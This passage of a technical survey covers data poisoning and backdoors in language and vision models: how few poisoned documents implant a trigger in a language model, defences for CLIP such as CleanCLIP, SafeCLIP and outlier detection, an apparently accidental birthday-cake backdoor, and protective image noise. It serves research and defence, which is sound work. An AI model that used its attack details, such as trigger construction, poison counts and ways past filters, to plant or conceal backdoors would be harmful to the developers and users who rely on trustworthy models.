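The best evidence that poisoning requires a fixed number of samples, rather than a minimum share of the training data, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added training documents in which random text followed the phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

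Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made little difference to the attack. Larger models learn more from each example, but this result suggests that the attack didn't depend on that to overcome the larger amount of clean text. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The findings may not extend to production models, which can be much larger than 13 billion parameters, or to behaviours that are harder to teach than producing gibberish.

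Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss in a language model's general quality grew with the poisoned share of its training data, ε, roughly as Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Ordinary smooth models of training predict a = 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers.

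They explained this with a simplified linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In the model, damage is proportional to the poisoned share raised to an exponent that depends on q, a number describing how rare the extremes are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth of its original value would reduce the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second.

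The two language-model studies don't conflict, because clean data counteracts damage to a model's general quality but does little to remove a backdoor. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them does little to weaken the model's response to it. Unlearnable examples are more like general damage, since they do little harm when enough of the other images are clean.

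The same reasoning should apply to a checkerboard patch, so a fixed number is plausible for image backdoors too. Nobody has shown this at the scale of LAION-5B, however, and the number of times a model trains on each picture may also matter. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes over their dataset. At DataComp's largest scale, a model trained on the whole pool trains on each picture about once. Filtering the pool to DataComp's recommended 1.4 billion pairs doesn't change the number of training steps, so the model trains on each remaining picture about nine times, including any poison the filter missed.

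For some datasets, the attacker may not need to know which rule holds. In 2023, $1,000 bought control of 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M and 0.10% of those in COYO-700M, well above the 0.01% that gave a 50% success rate on Conceptual Captions. Finding enough of those images with captions about the right class was harder.

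## Cleaning web-scale data, and an accidental backdoor, 2023–2026

Hashes can't detect poison that was already in place when the curator listed a picture, and the older defences are hard to apply to captioned data. The spectral signatures method compares pictures within one class, but captions don't sort pictures into classes. Certified voting would need tens of thousands of separately trained CLIP models. From 2023, researchers developed defences for CLIP itself, which repair a poisoned model, change how the model is trained, or delete suspicious pictures from the data. One search for suspicious pictures found what looks like an accidental backdoor.

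### Repairing a poisoned model

*CleanCLIP* starts with a model that has already learned a backdoor. In this model, the embeddings of a picture and a copy with the trigger added had a cosine similarity of about 0.19, compared with about 0.8 in a clean CLIP model, because the trigger affected the embedding much more than the rest of the picture did.

The trainer fine-tunes the model on clean picture-caption pairs to minimise

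λ₁L_CLIP + λ₂L_self.

L_CLIP is the ordinary CLIP loss. L_self matches each picture with an altered copy and each caption with a reworded copy. This matching makes the model organise pictures without using their captions, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's captions.

A patch backdoor for "banana" had an attack success rate of 99.94%. Fine-tuning with L_CLIP and L_self together for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs reduced this to 10.46%, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. L_CLIP alone left the attack success rate at 99.8%. L_self alone reduced it to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 13.1% because the model began to lose its ability to match pictures with captions.

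The repair processes about 0.5% as many pairs as the original training did, so anyone who has clean pairs can run it with little compute. When the repair used only 10,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 53% of the time. Training on the poisoned data with the same combined loss from the start helped little, and the attack succeeded 90.7% of the time, so the method depends on data that the trainer can trust.

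### Training on data that may contain poison

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, a training method that needs no clean data. It keeps a changing pool of random captions, about 2% as large as the dataset. On every third pass through the data, it replaces each picture's caption with the pool caption whose embedding is closest to that of the original caption.

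Suppose an attacker has captioned a photograph of a deer as a truck. Early in training, the photograph's embedding is not yet close to captions about trucks, so the pool usually supplies a caption that isn't about trucks. A correctly captioned photograph of a deer will often get another caption about deer, so the model still learns something useful.

RoCLIP also makes random changes to the pictures and captions, which is ordinary data augmentation. On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP reduced successful targeted attacks from 15 out of 16 to two, and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. Training took about 6% longer. In a smaller test, the augmentation provided most of the protection. On its own, it reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 75% to 12.5% and that of backdoor attacks from 42.3% to 0.33%. Adding the pool brought both to zero, but lowered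 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1%.

The pool costs more accuracy when the trainer has to use it more often. With 0.05% poison and the pool in use on every second pass, zero-shot accuracy averaged 9.7 percentage points below that of ordinary CLIP across ten datasets. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) reported this loss in *Better Safe than Sorry: Pre-training CLIP against Targeted Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, where they proposed SafeCLIP as a replacement. It works in four steps:

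1. Train on pictures and captions separately for five passes, so that deer end up near other deer and captions about trucks near other captions about trucks.
2. Train once on all the pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss, but with steps about a hundredth of the usual size, so that only broad matches form.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair and fit two bell curves to the results. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the "safe" set.
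4. Match pictures with captions only in the safe set, and keep training on the remaining pictures and captions separately. After each pass, score all the pairs again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data.

In a test of SafeCLIP on a million pairs, the first safe set held 11.4% of the data, and the share of poison in it was 0.000375%, down from 0.05%. By the end of a 64-pass run, the safe set held about 80% of the data. SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of most attacks to 0% and kept accuracy at about the level of ordinary CLIP. Its developers' timings imply that a 48-pass run takes about 23% longer, if the warm-up passes are in addition to the 48. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of a newer attack, also reports that SafeCLIP removes nearly all of a backdoor but describes its overhead as impractically high.

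SafeCLIP assumes that a partly trained model will give the image and caption in a poisoned pair a low similarity score. This is reasonable for a deer captioned as a truck, but less so for a clean-label attack, in which the caption is correct.

### Sparse neighbourhoods

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for a different sign of poison. (Huang also led the 2021 work on unlearnable examples.) They trained a CLIP model on the suspect data as usual, letting it learn any backdoor, and then compared each picture's embedding with those of a random batch of 2,048 pairs.

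The model represents triggered pictures mainly by their trigger, so their embeddings lie close together, away from those of other pictures. If 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned pictures on average. A triggered picture will therefore usually be the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours will be clean pictures some distance away, whereas an ordinary picture of a dog will have many similar pictures nearby.

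The simplest score is the distance from a picture q to its k-th nearest neighbour, written d_k(q). The researchers set k to 16. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q)/d_k(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o.

In a simple example with k = 2, five clean pictures lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a poisoned one lies at 9. The poisoned picture's two nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its distance to the second is 6. The same distance is 2 for the picture at 4 and 1 for the picture at 3, so the poisoned picture's score is (6/2 + 6/1)/2 = 4.5. The clean picture in the middle scores 1 because its neighbours' surroundings are as crowded as its own. The one at 4 scores 2, so a clean picture at the edge of a group also looks slightly unusual.

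If the batch contained three poisoned pictures, at 9, 9.1 and 9.2, they would be one another's neighbours. The one at 9.1 would score only 0.5, and the method would miss it, so the method works best when poison is rare. With 10% of the data poisoned, a batch holds about 205 poisoned pictures, and SLOF's AUC for ranking poisoned pictures above clean ones fell to 0.63. Raising k to 256, which forced the neighbourhood to include pictures outside the poisoned group, restored it to 0.9999. But the method tolerated more poison than the example suggests. At 5% poison, or about 100 pictures per batch, its AUC was still 0.9987 with k at 16.

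A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), accounts for the number of directions in which embeddings vary locally. In three dimensions, doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight, so a distance ratio of 2 means the neighbourhood is eight times sparser. DAO therefore raises each distance ratio to the power of the estimated local dimension.

### Detection scores

The table gives SLOF's AUC for six kinds of poison. The vision transformer is ViT-B-16.

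| Poison | ResNet-50, attack success | ResNet-50, AUC | Vision transformer, attack success | Vision transformer, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.9986 | 99.8% | 0.9642 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 0.9710 | 19.0% | 0.7148 |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 0.9961 | 41.4% | 0.9771 |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.9985 | 12.2% | 0.9659 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 0.9988 | 95.8% | 0.8843 |
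| One target photograph | 100% | 0.9996 | 100% | 0.9851 |

The weakest result is for the clean-label attack on the vision transformer, where the three neighbourhood scores reached only 0.69 to 0.71. The attack succeeded just 19% of the time, so the model may not have learned the trigger well enough to separate the poisoned pictures from the rest. The low success rate can't be the whole explanation, because the warping attack succeeded even less often and was much easier to detect. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to detect poison, then training any model on the cleaned data.

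An AUC near 1 can still mean many false alarms when poison is rare. The researchers could download only 2.3 million of the pairs in Conceptual Captions because many links had expired, so poisoning 0.01% of them meant 230 pictures. To catch 95% of the patched pictures, SLOF also had to flag 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,750. For the clean-label attack on ResNet-50, it had to flag 11.2% of the clean ones, or roughly 258,000. In both cases, almost all the flagged pictures would be clean.

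Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older detection methods. This excludes training the model that makes the embeddings, which takes about 100 processor-hours. A trainer who then starts again on the cleaned data has to train twice. Scoring time should grow in proportion to the size of the dataset, because the method compares each picture with only one batch, so 5 billion pairs would take the same four processors about three weeks.

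### Removing a tenth of the data

Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 CLIP model on the rest. They also ran RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on the poisoned data. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poison | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
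| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| One target photograph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP did far worse here than in their developers' tests, where SafeCLIP had almost completely stopped the overlaid picture and the targeted attacks. The last row is less informative than it looks because this study targeted a single photograph, so the only possible results were 0% and 100%. But the researchers also tested SafeCLIP's pair scoring on its own, and for the photo filter and the overlaid picture it did little better than guessing, or slightly worse.

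Removing the data barely affected zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which was 16.2–17.1% before filtering and 15.8–16.7% after. With RoCLIP, it was 12–15%. When the researchers also matched pictures with pictures and captions with captions, much as SafeCLIP does, accuracy rose to at least 17.4% and no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time.

This is partly because many of the deleted pictures were useless. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the missing picture's caption. But average accuracy might not reveal the loss of rare subjects. A filter that removes pictures in sparse neighbourhoods could also discard the uncommon ones, such as waterbirds on land, that a trainer needs to correct a shortcut, though the study did not measure this.

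The researchers tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to make the poisoned pictures look normal by adding their SLOF score to the training loss. This instead made detection slightly easier. However, the attack requires control of training, and someone who posts pictures on the web controls only the data. *BadCLIP++* reports that data filters don't consistently detect some newer poisons. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned captions could get past RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP.

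### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues then ranked the pictures in Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. They found near-identical pictures among the highest-scoring ones, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis had planted a working backdoor in the same dataset with 300 pictures.

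To test whether a model had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make any picture match the caption. They replaced each picture x with

x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x,

where Δ is the pattern and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern covers the picture completely, and where m is 0, the picture shows through. The search adjusted both to bring the embedding of x′ close to that of the caption, with penalties for a large mask and for rough patterns.

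The pattern they found for their own model redirected 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures. They repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and the new pattern redirected 98.92%. The OpenCLIP model was trained on Conceptual 12M, but the 798 copies were in Conceptual Captions, so it is unclear how many copies of the cake were in its training data.

The discovery also complicates the results of *CleanCLIP*, which took its 100,000 clean pairs from Conceptual Captions. If the cakes were as common in that repair set as in the full dataset, it contained about 30 of them.

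### Backdoor or adversarial patch?

A high success rate doesn't prove that the repeated cakes created a backdoor, because enough optimisation can often find a patch that forces a prediction even from a model without one. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran the same search for "a photo of great white shark". In two attempts, the resulting patterns redirected only 45.37% and 13.09% of pictures.

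The comparison is uneven, though. The search for the cake started from one of the cake pictures with the mask fully on, so the first x′ was already a picture of the cake. The shark searches started from random values. A fairer control would start the shark search from a picture of a shark, or start both searches from random values, and would limit all the masks to the same area. It would also test many captions, only some of which appear hundreds of times with near-identical pictures.

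The most convincing test would be to remove the 798 cakes, retrain the model and repeat the search, which would take about another 100 processor-hours. If the success rate stayed near 92%, the pattern would be an adversarial patch, or the model would have learned about birthday cakes from other pictures. If it fell to the level of comparable captions, the repeated cakes would be the cause. A quicker check would be to paste an unoptimised cake into a corner of each test picture, since a planted trigger normally works without further search.

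Even a positive result would leave a question of definition, because a picture with a birthday cake pasted onto it does contain a birthday cake, so the caption is partly right. The model's mistake is to give the cake too much weight relative to the rest of the picture.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues had raised this difficulty with their hats and tennis balls, and they also examined the assumptions that existing defences use to get around it. Spectral signatures and, by the same logic, local outlier detection rely on poisoned pictures lying apart from clean ones inside the network. Another defence relies on the assumption that learning the poison doesn't help a model classify clean pictures. Certified voting relies on each useful feature appearing in more pictures than the attacker can alter, which is doubtful for real data, where many useful features are rare.

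Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on pictures with a certain feature when exactly k of its training pictures have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed much more than another picture of grass helps with grass. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

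The researchers estimated strength by training 100,000 small networks per experiment, each on a random part of a poisoned CIFAR-10, and recording how including each picture changed predictions on the others. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported one another and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 20%. In one experiment with 1.5% poison, this raised accuracy on triggered test pictures from 19.9% to 85.1%, while spectral signatures raised it only to 31.0%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

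The assumption failed at first in an experiment with 5% poison. Half of the dataset still contained so many triggered pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. The birthday cake might present the same problem. Removing one of its 798 copies would probably change nothing, so a test would have to remove most of them.

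The method takes far too much computation to use on CLIP. At 100 processor-hours per model, training 100,000 models would take 10 million processor-hours, even on a dataset as small as Conceptual Captions. A high score also doesn't prove that an attacker planted the feature, since a strong natural feature would get a high score too. Someone would still have to decide whether the model should use it.

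The origin of a cue may not matter much to a trainer who only wants a reliable model. Nearly 800 copies of one cake image teach a model little about cakes, so deleting most of them is sensible whether or not anyone planted them. Intent matters more when someone has to report an attack, or when a defence would otherwise delete a feature the model needs.

### Checking a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a test for models that an untrusted party may have fine-tuned. It searches for trigger words in the text encoder, so it would not find a trigger patch added to images.

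A text encoder splits a sentence into pieces called tokens and gives each one an embedding. In a backdoored encoder, a trigger word draws most of the network's attention, and all the token embeddings become similar. AMDET inserts an artificial embedding near the start of ordinary sentences and adjusts it until it has the same effect as a trigger word. It also pushes the result away from the sentence's original meaning and from the output of a reference model, such as the official CLIP release.

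The search also found triggers in harmless models. In OpenAI's official CLIP, Wang and colleagues found embeddings that made an image generator produce almost the same picture whatever else the prompt contained. They call these natural backdoor features and compare them to adversarial perturbations. To distinguish them from planted triggers, they measured how the loss changes around the embedding. The loss around a planted trigger usually forms a smooth, bowl-shaped dip, because someone has trained the model to respond to it, while the loss around a natural one is irregular.

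Across 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 harmless models, AMDET found 88.9% of the backdoors on average, and 91.9% of its alarms were correct. Each test took five to six minutes on one graphics processor. If each comparison used equal numbers of backdoored and harmless models, the figures for CLIP imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless CLIP models. Real collections probably contain a far smaller share of backdoored models. If 10 out of 1,000 were backdoored, the test would find about nine and raise about 130 false alarms.

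AMDET also depends on the reference model and detected no backdoors without it. Comparing a model with the official release can show what a later fine-tuner added, but the official release may itself have learned a backdoor from its training data.

A more capable attacker could avoid such tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can use the backdoor, and checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure won't reveal the backdoor if the trainer chose the random numbers. This result applies to attackers who control training and doesn't show that someone who can only post pictures could do the same.

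A user can also clean each picture before classifying it, without changing the model. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a defense that finds the parts of a picture that most affect its embedding and cleans the suspicious ones, without access to the model's parameters or any clean data. Against three kinds of attack on subsets of ImageNet, it reduced average success rates from 82–97% to 4–6%. The defense is better suited to triggers that are patches than to triggers that filter the whole picture, and it might well treat a tennis ball as a trigger.

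Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data or pretrained components. It doesn't prescribe a method. Because the clause refers to attacks, it doesn't seem to cover a backdoor that nobody planted, such as the birthday cake.

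## What starting from a pretrained model changes, 2020–2026

Most studies of protective noise used networks trained from random parameters. In practice, people often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for the new task. A pretrained model already has features for recognising objects, so it may depend less on a shortcut in the new data, but it may also retain shortcuts from its earlier training.

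### Learning from rare counterexamples

Some of the early evidence came from language models. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied a task in which a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. In the training data, the second sentence usually follows when the two share most of their words, so word overlap is a shortcut. The shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the second is "The manager saw the tourists", which doesn't follow.

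The researchers tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut. Guessing gets about 50% of the pairs right. The language model BERT scored 49.9% when trained from random parameters and 62.5% when pretrained. A larger model, pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

In 727 of the 393,000 training pairs, the second sentence used only words from the first but didn't follow from it, which clearly contradicted the shortcut. Tu and colleagues removed pairs like these, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no such harm. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but didn't make them resistant to the shortcut when there were none. On a second task, which depended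 on subtle changes in word order, pretraining barely helped even with counterexamples in the data.

### Features that are already there

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of image classifiers to separate the features a network has learned from how it uses them. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% after ordinary training and 91.1% after last-layer retraining. Group DRO reached 90.6%, and retraining the last layer did not improve it. The researchers concluded that Group DRO works mainly by giving better weights to features that ordinary training also produces.

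Many of these features came from ImageNet. When the researchers fitted only a last layer to the ImageNet features, without first training the network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 88.2%. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 94.0% this way and 94.3% after training on Waterbirds. That version of ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird, so the benchmark partly measures what the network learned in pretraining. Networks that started from random parameters did much worse on Waterbirds, though the gap was smaller for hair colour in CelebA.

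But a network can have good features and still rely on the background. The ResNet-50 with 68.8% worst-group accuracy was also pretrained on ImageNet, as were the networks in most published Waterbirds experiments. Pretraining made the repair easier, but ordinary training still produced a last layer that relied on the shortcut.

### Protected images and a pretrained network

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that pretraining often helps even when every training image has protective noise. They fine-tuned all the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images and measured clean test accuracy. Tu and colleagues' results would suggest that pretraining can't help much in this case, because a fully protected dataset has no counterexamples.

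The table compares starting from a pretrained model with training from scratch. The last column shows a network pretrained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Transferable noise is meant to work across networks and datasets. Game-based noise comes from a generator that models the protector and the trainer as opponents in a game. BAIT is the researchers' own method.

| Noise | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on house numbers |
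|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | – |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% | 28.33% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% | 37.91% |
| Transferable | 10.67% | 82.72% | 49.00% |
| Synthetic blocks | 13.54% | 54.20% | 38.53% |
| Game-based | 13.25% | 23.17% | 15.55% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 9.75% |

With ImageNet pretraining, transferable noise lowered the trainer's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The game-based noise remained effective against ResNet-18, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy on it. Pretraining on house numbers, which have little in common with animals and vehicles, helped much less. This supports the explanation that pretraining helps by providing features suited to the new task, and not simply by replacing random parameters.

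To test the explanation, Li and colleagues took the pretrained ResNet-18, which has four main groups of layers, and progressively replaced the groups with randomly initialised ones until nothing pretrained was left. Test accuracy on the protected data fell consistently as they replaced more groups. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. On images with error-minimising noise, the parameters of a network trained from scratch moved little, while those of the pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean images. The pretrained network's accuracy on the training images and on clean test images rose together, so it was learning about the objects.

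A head start probably matters because images that a network already classifies confidently have little influence on training. A network trained from scratch learns the noise first, but a new last layer on pretrained features can quickly learn to use the objects instead. By LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula, if the objects bring an image's margin to 3, its influence falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, so training on it does little to teach the network the noise. The language models in Tu and colleagues' study may not have had this head start, because they could probably detect word overlap as easily as meaning.

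The exact accuracies depend on the fine-tuning settings. Li and colleagues' settings were far from the best available, since the pretrained network reached only 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about ten points below what other researchers get by training from scratch.

### Binding noise to the wrong labels

BAIT, short for Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets, tries to make noise that outweighs the pretrained features. It uses one noise pattern per class, with the usual limit of 8/255. Write x^i for an image of class i, y^i for its label and δ^i for that class's noise. The protector looks for the noise that minimises

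E[ L(f_θ(x^i + δ^j), y^j) ], with j ≠ i,

where θ are the parameters that minimise E[ L(f_θ(x^i + δ^i), y^i) ].

The second line describes the trainer, who fits dogs with dog noise to the label "dog". The first line requires the trained network to label a dog with cat noise as "cat". Ordinary error-minimising noise only has to help the network reach the correct label, which the network may already largely be able to do from the picture alone. Here the noise has to override the picture, because it must make the network label a dog as "cat".

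Solving both parts exactly would take too much computation, so BAIT starts with a pretrained surrogate network and repeats three steps:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for one step on images with their own class's noise and correct labels.
2. Put another class's noise on each image, and adjust the noise so that the copy is more likely to predict that other class.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step with the new noise.

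BAIT uses progressively harder wrong classes in three stages. It first picks the wrong class that the surrogate ranks as most likely, then a random one, and finally the least likely one. Accuracy after training on the protected images was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the second added, and 14.40% with all three. The protector releases each image with its correct label and its own class's noise, so BAIT uses the wrong labels only to make the noise.

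Older methods remained less effective than BAIT even with a pretrained surrogate. Error-minimising noise left 59.84% accuracy, and robust noise left 56.08%. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, BAIT worked almost as well when its surrogate started from random parameters, leaving 22.83% accuracy compared with 20.77% for a pretrained surrogate. BAIT's improvement therefore seems to come mostly from its objective.

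### Other networks and countermeasures

When the protector used the same architecture as the trainer, BAIT reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 14.82% for a pretrained ResNet-50, 20.32% for DenseNet-121 and 22.14% for VGG-11. Noise made with a ResNet-18 also transferred to other architectures, including vision transformers, better than noise from older methods. Transformers were generally more resistant to protection, and one kept more than 90% accuracy on images with transferable noise.

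BAIT was less effective with more classes. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to 20.77%, well below the 55.73% for clean images but still about 20 times chance. BAIT noise made on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 24.91% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, compared with 44–48% for the older methods.

Three common augmentations that erase or blend parts of images raised accuracy to at most 21.08%. JPEG compression did little at moderate settings. At quality 20, accuracy was 27.48%, but at quality 10 it rose to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed just as heavily. Li and colleagues point out that images compressed this heavily have obvious visual flaws, though these matter little to a trainer who only wants an accurate model.

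The study did not test adversarial training, UEraser, orthogonal projection or purification with a diffusion model. Orthogonal projection is a particular concern because it worked best against noise with one pattern per class, the kind BAIT uses. The 14.40% figure is therefore good evidence that BAIT works against ordinary fine-tuning, but weak evidence that it works against a trainer who suspects the images are protected.

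Clean images weaken BAIT, as they do older kinds of noise. When 90% of CIFAR-10 carried BAIT noise, the pretrained network reached 71.88% accuracy, compared with 67.57% when it was trained on only the clean 10%.

### Frozen layers

A trainer can also freeze some of the pretrained layers so the new data can't change them. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network has four blocks, with block 1 closest to the pixels. The table gives clean test accuracy.

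| Frozen blocks | Clean images | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Neural tangent | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 18.5% | 17.3% | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| 3 and 4 | 93.4% | 43.2% | 24.8% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 55.5% | 29.4% | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 90.5% | 64.9% | 45.8% | 67.1% | 79.3% |

Freezing the first two blocks weakened the protection most. It raised accuracy on autoregressive noise, which resists several other countermeasures, from 13.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points. Li and colleagues also found that freezing either of the first two groups of layers raised accuracy for several kinds of noise, while freezing later groups lowered it.

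The first row is hard to interpret because the table's caption describes it as training with no frozen layers, while the discussion describes it as training from scratch. If the network did start from pretrained parameters, the 18.5% for error-minimising noise conflicts with Li and colleagues' 61.82%.

Wang, Ni and colleagues argue that early pretrained layers filter protective noise because they respond to patterns typical of natural images, which most of the noise doesn't resemble. Freezing these layers lets less of the noise through, since training would otherwise adapt them to it. The protection weakened further when the researchers pretrained the network in a way that made it respond more to the content of the pictures, which supports their explanation.

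The researchers first tried making noise for one specific set of pretrained parameters. This restored some protection, but the protection transferred poorly to networks with other pretrained parameters, and a protector rarely knows which model a trainer will download. Their second method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, requires the noise to resemble natural image content in the early layers, so that it reaches the later ones. They report that it beat existing methods both with frozen layers and with the content-focused pretraining.

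### Fine-tuning models that answer questions

Large vision-language models write answers to questions about pictures. Companies adapt them by fine-tuning on pictures paired with questions and answers. *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why older protective noise may fail against this fine-tuning. Pretraining already enables the model to recognize what a protected picture shows, and if only the picture carries noise, the model can still learn from the text.

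Their method, MMGuard, therefore adds faint noise to the picture and a short trigger phrase to the text, and adjusts the noise to make the correct answer easy to predict. It also steers the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the answer, towards the noise and the trigger. The model should then learn to answer from these cues and do badly on ordinary pictures and questions.

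Zhao and colleagues tested MMGuard on nine open models and six datasets. They report that it consistently lowered performance, even when the protector knew nothing about the trainer's model, and that it still worked against countermeasures such as purification and adversarial training. The trigger phrase may be its weak point, since a reader can see it and a trainer could have another model reword every question. Protection can't remove what the model learned before fine-tuning. At most, it keeps the trainer from benefiting from the new data or makes the model worse than it was.

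### CLIP and animal backgrounds

A model pretrained on web data also learns the regularities in that data. Early tests suggested that CLIP relied less on spurious cues than networks trained on ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. They built CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each in a common and an uncommon setting. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow and on grass. All the photographs are real, which avoids the flaws of cut-and-paste images.

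CLIP models did notably worse on the uncommon backgrounds, whether trained on LAION or on OpenAI's data. *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* reports that ImageNet networks were more robust than CLIP on these photographs. It also argues mathematically that learning to match pictures with captions gives no extra protection against spurious cues. If most captions that mention polar bears accompany pictures of snow, a model can use the snow to find the right caption. Wang, Lin and colleagues report, however, that larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

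The comparison with ImageNet networks may be biased against CLIP, the opposite of the bias in the older tests. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) note in *Concept Regions Matter* that CounterAnimal's two halves were divided according to CLIP's accuracy. A test set chosen for CLIP's mistakes will tend to make other networks look better.

Agarwal and colleagues also questioned whether backgrounds caused the mistakes. They grouped similar parts of each picture, hid one group at a time and measured how much CLIP's prediction weakened. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the parts that mattered most lay mainly in the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the pictures in the easier half and 46.6% in the harder half, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of these mistakes, respectively, were background-driven. Such mistakes affected about 2.0% of the easier pictures and 3.4% of the harder ones,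 which accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap in error rates between the halves. Far more mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

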